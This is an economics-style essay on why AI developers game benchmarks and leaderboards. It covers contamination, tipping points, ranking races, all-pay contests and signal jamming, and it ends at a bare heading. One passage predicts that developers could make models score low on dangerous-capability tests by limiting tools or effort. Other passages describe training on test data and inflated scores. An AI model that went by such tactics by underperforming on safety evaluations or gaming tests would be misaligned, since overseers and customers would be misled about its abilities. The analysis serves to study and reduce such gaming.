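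The example has two stable outcomes, one where everyone is honest and one where everyone games, because in either case no developer gains by switching alone. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), a paper on how AI agents can learn a group's conventions, connects strategic complements with games of this type, in which one player's switch makes the others want to switch too. The formula gives only the gain from switching, so it doesn't establish that developers are worse off when all of them game. They would be if gaming used up money and left the ranking unchanged.

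Real developers would also have different tipping points. Suppose five developers start gaming when the share of their rivals who game reaches 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The first games even if no rival does. That leads the second to start, then the third, and so on until all five game. If the second developer's tipping point were 1/3 instead of 1/4, only the first would game. An outsider comparing the two groups might conclude that they had very different standards, even though only one developer's tipping point differed slightly.

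How many rivals a developer faces depends on what customers compare. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) allows for many overlapping leaderboards, such as one for open-weight models or for models below a certain price, because customers have different requirements. Dozens of developers may appear on the overall ranking while only three or four compete for a given kind of customer. By the arithmetic above, such small groups would shift to gaming most easily.

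An honest developer also has to guess how many of its rivals are gaming, though outsiders can sometimes find clues. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how, in 2023, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but not newer ones.

The developer's decision therefore depends on the share of rivals it believes are gaming. If every developer in the example believed that more than a third of its rivals gamed, all would start, and the belief would become true. Loose accusations of benchmaxxing could push developers to game in this way even if the accusations were false.

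### Why might the share of gaming rivals matter?

The example assumes that a developer gets less blame when others do the same, and two cases offer some support for this. Only Meta was criticised over Llama 4. When three companies' models were found to have memorised solutions to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's reputation suffered more than any company's. Only Meta clearly acted on purpose, so the cases aren't equivalent, but customers have no obvious company to avoid when all the leading models share a problem. Norms inside companies may also weaken as staff see their peers gaming benchmarks.

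Prizes with a cut-off can also give a developer a reason to follow a rival who games. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* describes a developer that earns a prize only if its model ranks first on a leaderboard. A few extra points gain nothing for a developer with a comfortable lead, but they could win back the whole prize if a rival games its way just ahead.

An honest developer may also start gaming because staying honest loses it too much money. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argues that bad conduct often spreads because of competition rather than greed. If one firm hires children, it cuts its costs and can lower its prices. Its competitors must then hire children too or go out of business. In less extreme cases, the owner of an honest firm earns less. Shleifer treats ethical conduct as something people buy more of when they are richer, so this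 owner becomes less willing to pay for it.

This could make rivals' choices affect a developer's decision even in the contamination game. Suppose that each developer also earns 1 unit from other business. If its rivals were honest, a developer would earn 1.11 by gaming and 1.00 by abstaining, so honesty would cost it about 10% of what it could earn. If its rivals gamed, it would earn 0.71 by gaming and 0.60 by abstaining, so honesty would cost it about 15%. A developer willing to give up at most 12.5% of its possible earnings would therefore stay honest among honest rivals but start gaming if its rivals did.

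By this reasoning, rich companies should hold out longest. Shleifer suggests that protesters can persuade Nike not to hire children because its name earns it extra profit, while a firm without that profit has little choice but to hire them. Yet when Meta gamed Chatbot Arena, it was among the most profitable companies in the world and could have absorbed any losses from an honest result.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, place less blame on competition. They model suppliers who care about their profits and the harm they do, and customers who reward bad conduct, for instance because misleading product claims fool them. When competition is tougher, a scrupulous supplier loses more customers, but prices are also lower, so each lost customer would have brought in less profit. Under the paper's assumptions, the two effects cancel exactly, and suppliers behave no worse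 in a more competitive market.

The result fails if suppliers can't adjust their prices. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when prices are fixed and customers reward bad conduct, ethical choices are strategic complements, meaning that one supplier's lower standards encourage others to lower theirs. They also find that tough competition can lead non-profits and highly ethical firms to imitate less ethical rivals, because even these organizations have to cover their costs.

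The Inria team's position was similar. It gave its models away, so it could not make up for a lower score by cutting the price. A company that charges businesses to use its models can do so, and may feel less pressure to copy a rival's gaming. Developers of free consumer chatbots are closer to the Inria team's position, because they can't cut the price either.

Rivals' gaming can even make honesty more attractive. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), a study of contests between teams, includes an equilibrium in which one team is certain to cheat and the contestant on the other team does best by staying honest. For example, an honest contestant may win by default if cheats are disqualified. An AI developer that expected journalists or researchers to expose the leader's gaming might likewise choose to keep a clean record and wait. Gaming would then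 be a strategic substitute, meaning that one developer's gaming would make others less likely to game.

### Telling the two games apart

In the contamination game, a developer games to the same extent whatever its rivals do. If detection becomes harder or a high score becomes more valuable, all developers start gaming or do more of it at about the same time. They are all responding to the same change, though it can look as if gaming is spreading from one to another. If one developer stops for its own reasons, the others continue as before.

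In the tipping example, the outcome depends on history. Two fields with identical rewards and penalties could end up with honest reporting in one and widespread gaming in the other, because somebody once gamed in the second. A single newcomer who games could lead the rest of an honest field to follow, and a prominent developer's withdrawal could begin a return to honesty.

The cleanest evidence that developers follow a rival would come from an event that changed how much one developer gamed without changing the risks of gaming for the others. Meta's exposure in 2025 doesn't qualify. If other developers gamed less afterwards, it might have been because Meta did, or because they had learned that outsiders check.

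Using data from Arena, Raman and colleagues find that developers improve more in the categories where they lag behind competitors, which hints that developers respond to one another. But real improvement and gaming would both produce this pattern. Chance could also produce it, because after a model scores unusually low in one category, the developer's next model will often score closer to the developer's normal level.

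The games also need different remedies. In the contamination game, a promise to abstain would not last even if every developer made it, because each would gain 0.11 by breaking it, so the payoffs would have to change. With the numbers above, the penalty β would have to rise from 1 to more than 3.2 before abstaining became the best choice. Doubling the penalty would still halve the level of contamination, from 0.4 to 0.2. Godey and colleagues also recommend better detection, and tests on which contamination brings a smaller advantage or does more damage to the model.

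In the tipping example, developers could all stop gaming without any change in the payoffs. Suppose all five developers in a field are gaming and four stop. Each of the four now has one gaming rival out of four and would lose 0.25 by starting again. The fifth loses 1 by gaming alone, so it stops too. The main difficulty is that each developer needs to know the others have stopped but can't easily see their training data. Mutual inspection might be enough, even without fines.

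A voluntary pledge not to game benchmarks would be easy to set up and would help show why developers do it. If they kept the pledge without any new penalties, and outsiders could confirm this, it would suggest that they had been gaming because their rivals did. If they soon broke it, gaming probably benefited them whether or not their rivals did it.

### The case for staying honest

A developer needs to know how good its own model is. Reiter (2025), in *do llms cheat on benchmarks*, observes that software companies don't bypass their own tests, because the tests help them deliver better products. Reiter thinks academics in AI have weaker reasons to be careful, since they benefit from good benchmark results and their peers care little about how well they support those results.

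A company that loses track of quality can end up with worse models. In Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), a podcast interview, Chen says a leading AI company's models got worse for 6 to 12 months without anyone knowing. The story is hard to check, and it serves the interests of Surge AI, which sells evaluation services.

However, a company can keep private tests for its own use and game the public ones. Surge AI's *Benchmarks are broken* claims that researchers at leading developers already rely on human evaluations and leave academic benchmarks to the marketing department. If that's right, the need for an accurate internal measure is a weak reason not to inflate a public score. It is a stronger reason to avoid contamination than to avoid selective disclosure. Publishing only the best of several results leaves the model unchanged,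 whereas any damage from contaminated training remains in the model that customers use.

Reputation is a better reason to stay honest, at least for a company that expects to be in business for years. A year after Llama 4, people still doubted Meta's scores because of it. But the reward for gaming comes before the damage to reputation. Shleifer doubts that long-run market pressure keeps firms honest, because honest firms may not survive until investors learn that others manipulated their results. A start-up that needs a good launch to raise its next round of money faces this risk. A clean record is also worth little if customers cannot verify it or assume that every score is inflated.

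Customers can protect themselves, and honest developers, by trying models on their own work. Heiner describes a common cycle in which a developer launches a model with impressive charts, people find it worse than they expected, and accuse the developer of benchmaxxing. In the contamination game, customers who rely on their own trials reduce m, the reward for outscoring rivals. Gaming would no longer benefit a developer if m fell from 1 to below about 0.65, which would require many customers, but not all, to ignore the leaderboards.

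Some evidence suggests that customers don't choose models by rank alone. Raman and colleagues find that usage has become more spread out across developers as the top of the rankings has become more crowded. Their data comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Price and curiosity may explain part of the spread, and OpenRouter's users are probably better at testing models than most people. But developers have also kept distinct strengths, which gives customers a reason to choose a model that isn't ranked first.

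Specialising may help an honest developer resist the pressure. Thanassoulis (2022), in a theoretical paper on misconduct in competitive markets, finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by serving a niche, or if the ethical dilemma draws an emotional response. This finding may apply better to the small teams that release open models than to the few large companies competing for first place.

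## Does a race for first place on a leaderboard ever settle?

If a developer benefits only from its rank, an extra point helps only if it lifts the model past a rival. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this case as a game. They prove that the race can settle only if nobody games the benchmark, and that even then it won't settle if one developer can overtake the next with little effort.

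### The ranking game

Each developer has a model with a latent capability θ, which its rivals know but the evaluator doesn't. The developers all choose at once how much effort e to put into training for the benchmark. This effort raises the model's score, v(θ, e), but not its capability. Effort costs c(e), and each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. The developer ranked r-th receives a reward R(r), so its profit is R(r) − c(e).

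Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about the score. With equal effort, a more capable model scores higher. Extra effort never lowers a score, but it helps less and less until the score levels off. A weaker model needs more effort than a stronger one to reach the same score, and this gap in effort doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

To check these assumptions, the researchers trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. They used size as a stand-in for capability. The assumptions held on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and largely held on the others. But all five models came from one family, so the experiment can't show whether the assumptions hold between companies that train their models differently.

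If the developers reach a Nash equilibrium in which each settles on a fixed amount of effort, the ranking must match the models' true capabilities. If a weaker model were ahead, its developer would be spending effort to keep it there, and the stronger model's developer could take the place with no more effort. If the place is worth that effort to one of them, it is worth it to the other, so the order can't last.

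In such an equilibrium, nobody games the benchmark either. The developer in last place gets the last-place reward whatever it spends, so it spends nothing. The developer just above can then stay ahead without any effort, so it also spends nothing. The same reasoning applies to each developer up to first place.

That leaves universal honesty as the only candidate, and it is stable only if nobody would gain by breaking it. Let e(r) be the effort that the r-th developer needs to just pass the model above. The race settles if, for every pair of neighbours,

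c(e(r)) ≥ R(r − 1) − R(r)

In words, overtaking must cost at least as much as the higher rank adds in reward. Only neighbouring models need checking, because under these assumptions a jump over two models costs at least as much as the two single steps combined. If the condition fails for even one pair, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, so whatever fixed efforts the developers choose, at least one would gain by changing its own.

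### A race that goes in circles

Suppose developer A's model would honestly score 80 and developer B's would score 78. First place is worth 10 units and second place nothing. Each extra point takes training worth 3 units. The evaluator reports scores in whole points and ranks A first in a tie.

| Step | A's score | B's score | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 80 | 78 | 10 | 0 |
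| B overtakes | 80 | 81 | 0 | 1 |
| A responds | 81 | 81 | 7 | −9 |
| B gives up | 81 | 78 | 7 | 0 |
| A relaxes | 80 | 78 | 10 | 0 |

B gains 1 unit by overtaking A, but A can then win back first place for 3 units. To pass A again, B would need four extra points, which would cost 12 units for a prize of 10, so B gives up and returns to 78. A then no longer needs its extra point, and once A drops it to save money, B can overtake again.

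A developer can't get back what it has already spent on training, so each step is best understood as a decision about its next model. The theorem concerns a single round of simultaneous choices. The cycle shows why no pair of choices is stable, but real companies might not follow its steps in order.

The example also shows that only A, the developer with the better model, is pushed to follow its rival. A games only if B does, because it has its place on the leaderboard to defend. B games while A is honest and stops when A starts gaming too.

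### Close scores and large rewards

If first place were worth 9 units or less, B would have no reason to overtake and both developers could stay honest. They could also stay honest if A's model honestly scored 81, because B would then need four extra points. But if A's honest score were only 79, B could pass it for 6 units. A would respond, B would still gain by overtaking again, and A would have to respond a second time before B gave up. A smaller lead therefore makes the race longer and more expensive.

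Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about the role of rewards. In two places they write that flat rewards, or small differences in reward between ranks, prevent an equilibrium, but their theorem shows the opposite. If every rank earned the same reward, no developer would have a reason to climb, and the condition for an equilibrium fails only when the difference in reward is large compared with the cost of overtaking. They may have meant small differences in *scores*. Elsewhere they write, in line with the theorem, that rewards which decline smoothly down the ranking weaken the incentive to overtake.

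Developers are most tempted to game a benchmark when they are near a rank where the reward jumps. That rank is first place if only first place counts, and around tenth if the ten best models all get the same publicity.

Scores can bunch together on a saturated test, where all the leading models do well, or on a very hard one, where they all do badly. Chen and colleagues expect races in both cases, and cite Humanity's Last Exam as an example of the second. Their argument is convincing for very hard tests, because the models are far from their ceilings and a little practice may raise their scores a lot. In the Winogrande experiment, the fitted curves imply that one model could pass the next after just 18 training steps of eight examples each.

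The case is weaker for saturated tests. The differences between models are small, but the paper assumes diminishing returns, so each extra point takes more effort near the ceiling. Chen and colleagues list HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, among the saturated benchmarks. Yet in their HellaSwag experiments, no amount of extra training let a smaller Qwen model catch a larger one. They reply that their models differed greatly in size and that real competitors are closer in capability. That may well be right, but they didn't test it. Their proposed remedy, tune-before-test, relies on the same diminishing returns to make overtaking harder.

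### When developers are unpredictable

*Leaderboard Incentives* states in its abstract that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, and its conference listing repeats this. The proof, however, rules out only equilibria in pure strategies, where each developer makes a fixed choice. A game with no such equilibrium can still have one in mixed strategies, where each developer chooses at random with set probabilities.

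The example above has an equilibrium in which A games the benchmark in 10% of launches and B in 30%. If B games, it gains 1 nine times out of ten and loses 9 the other time, which averages zero, the same as staying honest. If A stays honest, it wins 10 in 70% of launches, which averages 7, the same as gaming. Neither can therefore do better by changing its odds. B's worse model comes first in the 27% of launches where B games and A doesn't.

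Economists have long studied such games as all-pay contests, in which every competitor spends resources but only the winner gets the prize. They have used these contests to model lobbying, research races and competition for promotion. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, observe that the basic version has no equilibrium in pure strategies, only in mixed strategies. If the strongest competitors are evenly matched, their spending adds up on average to the full value of the prize, and none of them can expect a profit.

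*Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel 2011) works out what happens when one of two competitors begins with a lead. The table applies this solution to two AI developers competing for a prize of 10 units, assuming that points have a constant cost and scores can take any value. It measures the lead by how much the weaker developer would have to spend to catch up.

| Cost of closing the lead | Chance that each developer games | Weaker developer's average spending | Stronger developer's average spending | Chance that the worse model ranks first |
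|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.95 | 4.05 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 4.55 | 2.45 | 45.5% |
| 6 | 40% | 3.20 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5% |
| 10 or more | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, overtaking costs at least as much as the prize is worth and nobody games, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' condition. In the other rows, the developer with the worse model spends more on gaming and wins less often.

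In the mixed equilibrium, the developers' behaviour settles into a pattern in which the leaderboard is regularly wrong. This changes what the non-existence theorem means in practice. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the main danger is endless competitive training rather than a stable but incorrect ranking. When the two models are nearly as good as each other, the leaderboard puts the better one first only slightly more often than a coin toss would, though a wrong ranking then does customers less harm.

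*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) allows for many unequal competitors and for costs that don't rise in a straight line. If there is one prize and the competitors have a clear order of strength, at most two take part, because a third could not expect to recover its costs. With three equal prizes, at most four take part. So if only first place on a leaderboard mattered, the pressure to game it would affect only the two developers closest to the top.

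That conclusion depends on what counts as strength. Chen and colleagues assume that effort costs every developer the same. They show that changing the units of effort can account for differences in cost. But the better model may then no longer score higher at equal effort, so their result about the correct ranking may not hold.

Suppose B is a rich company that can buy points for 1 unit each, while A still pays 3. B's honest score is again 78 and A's is 80, and first place is worth 10. By Siegel's method, B games the benchmark at every launch, and its worse model ranks first 83% of the time, up from 32% when both companies paid 3. A leaderboard could therefore favour the company that is best at preparing for tests.

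Companies choose their training data deliberately, but their choices may look random to rivals who can't see their budgets or deadlines. Amann and Leininger (1996) study contests between two bidders with private information, where each bidder has a definite best choice. They relate these choices to the mixed, or randomized, strategies of a contest in which everything is known.

### When the lead is unknown

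In the ranking game, developers know exactly how capable every rival's model is. Real developers can test models that are already public, but not the one a rival will launch next week, and published scores are a poor guide if they may be inflated.

Seel (2013), in *The Value of Information in Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*, studies a contest in which the weaker side doesn't know the size of the other's lead. A small change in what the weaker side believes about that lead can abruptly change the result. Suppose again that the prize is 10 units. If B thinks that closing A's lead would take effort worth anywhere from 0 to 9.9 units, with every value equally likely, it games as hard as if A had no lead, and the worse model ranks first half the time. If the range is 0 to 10.1 units, B never games. If B knew the lead each time, the worse model would rank first in about a third of cases with either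 range.

Real beliefs are not this precise, so the switch is unlikely to be this sharp. But the example shows that uncertainty can either stop a race or make it worse. A developer with a large hidden lead might deter gaming by revealing that lead, if rivals had reason to believe the evidence.

### When a small lead brings a small reward

Not all customers switch to a new AI model when it is one point ahead. Raman and colleagues treat the reward as the win rate, which rises gradually as an AI model improves. In their analysis, developers invest in real capabilities, so the competition can leave customers better off even if nobody's rank changes.

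For two developers and one capability, let f(x) be the ability that an investment x produces, and let σ(z) be the chance of beating a rival when ahead by z. If costs rise at a constant or increasing rate, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists when, for every z and x,

σ″(z) / σ′(z) ≤ −f″(x) / f′(x)²

The left side measures how quickly the win curve steepens, and the right side measures how quickly the returns on investment fall. For a developer that is behind, each step towards the rival can be worth more than the last, which tempts it to jump ahead. When the condition holds, returns fall fast enough to remove this temptation.

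With the Bradley-Terry win curve that Arena uses, the condition is that each unit of investment adds no more to a developer's odds of winning than the previous unit did. If the first unit raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, the second may raise them to 3:1 at most. The chance of winning would rise from 50% to 67% with the first unit and to no more than 75% with the second.

Raman and colleagues also give an example in which the win curve is so steep that a tiny lead decides almost every comparison. Ability rises linearly with investment, and no pure-strategy equilibrium exists, because either developer would gain by investing a little more when they are level, and the one behind would gain by overtaking when they are not. The ranking game is the extreme case, in which the smallest lead wins the whole reward. Whether a race settles therefore depends partly on how much weight customers and journalists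 give a narrow lead.

OpenRouter's users evidently don't give all their business to the model in first place on Arena. Between January 2025 and September 2026, models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the text these users processed. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a model 150 points behind would still win about 30% of its contests with the leader. Publicity may be more concentrated than usage, however, and a developer raising money might care more about publicity.

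### Do converging scores point to gaming?

Raman and colleagues' Arena data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold.

In the ranking game, this crowding would make gaming more tempting, because overtaking a rival takes less effort. But first place may have become less valuable. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers, which gives more weight to those with more usage, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. If the reward for moving up a place fell as fast as the effort required, the incentive to game would not have changed. Nobody has measured both the reward and the effort for the same developers.

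Crowded scores on Arena don't by themselves show that developers are gaming it, because honest competition can also bring scores together. Developers who all trained their models to please Arena's voters might end up with similar scores. But Raman and colleagues show that if returns diminish and developers work on their weaknesses, those behind can catch up because they have more easy improvements left.

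Their data fit this account. When a developer replaced its best model, its score tended to improve by 4.8 points more than usual in a category where it had trailed by 10 points more than usual. Random error in the votes explains little of this. When the researchers split 116,257 contests in half and compared each model's two scores, chance alone produced only about 1 point of apparent catching up for every 10 points of gap. Real variation in quality from one model to the next could explain more.

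The catching up is also not clear evidence that developers respond to one another. Raman and colleagues separated each gap into the developer's own weakness and its best rival's strength. Developers tended to improve in categories where they were weak, but the researchers found no sign that a stronger rival led to a better next model. The result would be the same if each developer fixed its own worst faults without looking at the leaderboard.

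The developers haven't become interchangeable either. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's models scored above what their overall level would predict in every quarter, or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than expected from their overall scores. This doesn't rule out gaming, because companies could all game the same leaderboard and still keep different strengths.

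Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of these changes. Testing the same models on new questions, as researchers did with GSM8K, would be a better way to look for gaming. If the leading models' scores were just as close on those questions, the convergence would probably be real, but if the old gaps reappeared, gaming would become a more likely explanation.

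## What is lost if readers know that every score is inflated?

Signal jamming wastes resources because developers keep using them to inflate scores that readers already discount. Much of the theory comes from economists' work on company managers, who try to impress employers and investors.

### Inflation that fools nobody

The economist Bengt Holmström described the problem in a model of managers' careers. Nobody knows how able a new manager is, so employers judge by results, and managers work extra hard to improve them. Employers expect this and allow for it, but a manager who eased off would look less able than the rest. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the model and found that its results stayed qualitatively the same.

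In Holmström's model, employers at least get the extra work. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, studies a more wasteful case, in which managers raise this year's earnings by giving up good investments that outsiders can't see. Investors know that managers do this and discount the reported earnings by the right amount. Stein argues that managers do it anyway, contrary to what many economists had claimed, because each manager has to take the discount as given. If one manager reported honest earnings, investors would discount those too, and the share price would end up too low.

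In the model, managers care about the share price because they sell a fraction π of their shares each year. Let r be the return that investors require, and let a be the amount by which an extra dollar of earnings raises their forecast for every later year. Managers keep borrowing from next year's earnings until one more dollar today costs the firm

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r)

next year. With r = 10%, π = 5% and a = 0.2, that comes to $1.27. Managers would turn down a hidden investment that returned 20%, although anything above 10% would make the firm more valuable.

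The pressure is weaker where current results are poor predictors of future ones. Stein's example is a biotechnology start-up with no product, whose investors give little weight to its earnings. By the same logic, a developer has little reason to inflate a benchmark score that nobody relies on.

A simpler version of the model fits benchmarks. Let an AI model's score be q + b, where q is its quality and b is the inflation, and let inflation cost the developer b²/2. Scores are noisy, so readers rely partly on what they already believed and give the score a weight w between 0 and 1. If each point of estimated quality is worth one unit of profit, another point of inflation earns the developer w and costs b, so the developer inflates until b = w.

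Readers can work this out too, so they subtract w from every score and get the right answer on average. Each developer spends w²/2 and gains nothing. Readers also subtract w from an honest developer's score, so the corrected score is too low by w. Since they give that score a weight of w, their estimate of the model's quality falls by w². The table shows the developer's payoff for w = 0.8, relative to its payoff from being honest when readers trust it.

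| | Readers expect honesty | Readers expect inflation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is honest** | 0 | −0.64 |
| **Developer inflates by 0.8** | +0.32 | −0.32 |

This is a second penalty for honesty, on top of the business that an honest developer loses to rivals who game. It can arise without rivals, since readers could suspect a lone developer just as much. But the suspicion doesn't make gaming more attractive, because the developer gains 0.32 by inflating in either column. The gain in the contamination game was likewise the same whatever the rivals did.

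A developer that could prove its score was honest would get 0 instead of −0.32. Developers would therefore benefit from a test they can't game, if readers trust it.

### How much do developers waste?

In a related model, developers know how good their own models are, and those with better models can raise their scores more cheaply. Scores then reveal each model's quality, but at a price. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate what share of the reward competitors burn in this way. In the simplest version, the share is

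β/(β + σ)

where β measures how steeply the reward rises with perceived quality, and σ how quickly the cost of a given score falls with true quality. Suppose that doubling a model's quality doubles the reward and halves the cost. Both numbers are then 1, and developers waste half of what they would have gained if they could have proved their quality for free. If doubling the quality cut the cost to an eighth, σ would be 3 and they would waste a quarter.

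The formula doesn't include the test's difficulty. Developers would inflate their scores less on a harder benchmark, but each point of inflation would take more effort, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. To reduce waste, an evaluator would need a test that gives a good model a bigger advantage over a poor one.

The wasted share grows with the number of competitors. If N developers compete for a single prize, the share is (N − 1)/N under simple assumptions about how their quality varies. Two developers would waste 50% and ten would waste 90%.

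### When some developers are better at gaming

If every developer inflates by the same amount, the ranking stays correct. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) does not assume equal inflation. In its model, each competitor has a natural action, which it would take if it had nobody to impress, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can do more. *Improving Information*, a set of slides by Frankel and Kartik, includes willingness to cheat in gaming ability, along with skill and private gain. A scrupulous AI developer would therefore have a low gaming ability, however good its engineers are.

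Suppose that inflating a score by b now reduces the developer's payoff by b²/(2γ), where γ is the developer's gaming ability. The best choice becomes b = wγ. Suppose also that developer A has the better model, but developer B is better at gaming or has fewer scruples.

| | Quality | Gaming ability | Score if w = 0.8 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer A** | 80 | 1 | 80.8 | 80.5 |
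| **Developer B** | 78 | 4 | 81.2 | 80.0 |

With a weight of 0.8, the worse model comes first. Even if readers know that scores are inflated by 2 points on average, B is still ahead after they subtract 2 from both. To correct the ranking, they would have to know how much each developer inflated its score.

When the weight w is 0.5, the better model ranks higher again. The order is wrong whenever w is above two-thirds. As the stakes rise, a score becomes a better measure of a developer's ability to game the benchmark and a worse measure of its model.

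Frankel and Kartik also find that new readers can make a signal less useful to the old ones. Suppose that only researchers read a benchmark at first, and a point on it is worth 0.5 to a developer. Investors start to read it too, which raises the value of a point to 0.8. The researchers now see the wrong model in first place, though they use the scores as they did before.

Readers could protect themselves by relying less on scores, but only if they all did so. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) compares decision-makers who make the best use of the data they receive with decision-makers who can commit to using it less. Suppose developers differ as much in gaming ability as in model quality, and the two are unrelated. Readers who subtracted the average inflation and took each score at face value would do no better than if they ignored the scores and treated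 all models as equal.

By their formulas, readers who each make the best use of the scores give them a weight of about 0.68, and their average squared error is 32% of the variation in quality. If all readers used a weight of 0.59 instead, developers would inflate less and the error would drop to 29%. But this restraint would be hard to sustain, because a single reader could then do better with a weight of 0.74. One reader's habits don't affect what developers do, so a reader who underuses the scores only makes a worse choice.

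#### Evidence from a Brazilian exam

The ability to game a test may itself be worth knowing about. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a Brazilian national exam originally used to measure high school quality. Federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times between 2009 and 2017, so similar students had much or little at stake depending on where they lived and when they took it.

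Higher exam stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public school students by roughly 10%. Private schools that focused on exam preparation made especially large gains, as critics of high-stakes exams would expect. Yet the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed in college and graduated, with correlations 10–30% higher. This held even among students on the same courses, so high scorers getting into better universities can't fully explain it. Students had improved at a wide range of skills, and the skills that improved most tended to be those that mattered in college.

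This is good evidence that preparation doesn't always ruin a test. It applies best to developers who train on the test task, since practising mathematics problems may make a model better at mathematics. It doesn't justify contamination, because students who prepare for an exam don't normally have the answers. Universities and customers also want to know different things. A university benefits for years from a student's capacity for hard work. A developer's skill at preparing for tests may help predict how good its future models will be, but a customer needs to know whether the current one works.

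### Who bears the cost?

Customers lose when they choose the worse model or have to run their own trials because they don't trust the scores. Checking a second leaderboard may not help. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) notes that different benchmarks generally rank the same models in conflicting orders.

Small developers lose if they have less money or skill for gaming benchmarks. In the example above, readers who subtract 2 points from every score underrate developer A by 1.2 points and overrate developer B by the same amount. They would underrate a developer that refused to game by 2 points. Developers who publish their training data are at a similar disadvantage, because anyone can look for test questions in it.

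*The Benchmark Trap* argues that leaderboards already favour rich companies, because competing on them takes large amounts of computing, private data and engineering work. It also argues that the most popular benchmarks test only English, so a team that improves AI for a less common language gets little recognition. These are arguments rather than measurements, and benchmarks can also help outsiders. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, mentions the recent news that "David beat Goliath on reasoning benchmarks", which shook global stock markets. Without a shared test, a little-known company would have found it harder to get attention.

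Researchers lose a way to tell which ideas work. If one model beats another, the cause may be a better design or more practice on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that such practice also confounds research on emergent abilities, which seem to appear only once models reach a certain size. Researchers could ignore the popular benchmarks, but *The Benchmark Trap* points out that their colleagues may then overlook their work.

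Inflated scores are harder for officials to deal with than for customers. Customers mostly compare one model with another, and equal inflation doesn't change which model scores higher. But it can lift an unsuitable system over a fixed legal standard unless officials know exactly how much to subtract. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies, finds that benchmarks are becoming more prominent in regulation while problems with gaming and poor incentives remain. If companies need good scores to satisfy regulators as well as customers, they will have even more reason to inflate them.

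### When a low score is better

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that the tests used to oversee AI are subject to the same competitive pressures as the products. A developer benefits if its model looks safe, so it would want a high score on a test of how reliably the model refuses harmful requests.

A developer would want a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score is usually easier to arrange than a high one, because the developer could give the model few tools or little time, or stop looking for better instructions once the model had failed. If officials expected this and assumed that every model was more dangerous than its score suggested, they would overestimate the danger of models that had been tested thoroughly.

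This is a prediction from incentives rather than a record of what developers have done. Commercial pressure also limits the predicted behavior in some fields. A company that advertises its model's skill at finding software flaws can't easily persuade officials that the same model would be useless to a hacker.

### The case for imperfect benchmarks

Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming, but argues that they have driven much of the progress in AI. Quanta Magazine reports that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Standard statistical advice was to keep test data locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed over it for years.

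The best evidence that this worked comes from image recognition. ImageNet was the focus of intense competition for nearly a decade, which could have produced models that were good at ImageNet and nothing else. To find out, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise making it as different as they could. They then trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

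Rankings carried over much better than scores. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes giving AI models tests made for humans, describes the same pattern in an earlier experiment. Researchers recreated the test sets of ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, and found that scores changed on the new images but the ranking held.

The signal-jamming model predicts this when everyone inflates by about the same amount. ImageNet's competitors trained on the same images, so they had less room to differ in how well they had prepared. The ImageNot result also shows that competition had led to better designs, since each design was trained from scratch on the new data. Much of the work of climbing the leaderboard was therefore useful research.

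The evidence is weaker for today's language models. *Position* accepts Hardt's case for benchmarks but limits it to models trained on the same data. Developers of language models choose their own data, so one may have prepared its model for a benchmark far more than another. Hardt recognises this problem and recommends tune-before-test. He also warns that when a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

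Even effort that improves nothing can be worthwhile if it helps people choose. Frankel and Kartik consider employers who invest more in workers they know to be good, and find that the benefit of telling workers apart outweighs the wasted effort if the workers differ enough in quality. A customer who plans to build a product on an AI model is in a similar position. But when the leading models are almost equally good, the information is less likely to be worth what developers spend to produce it.

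## How does gaming spread without anyone deciding to cheat?

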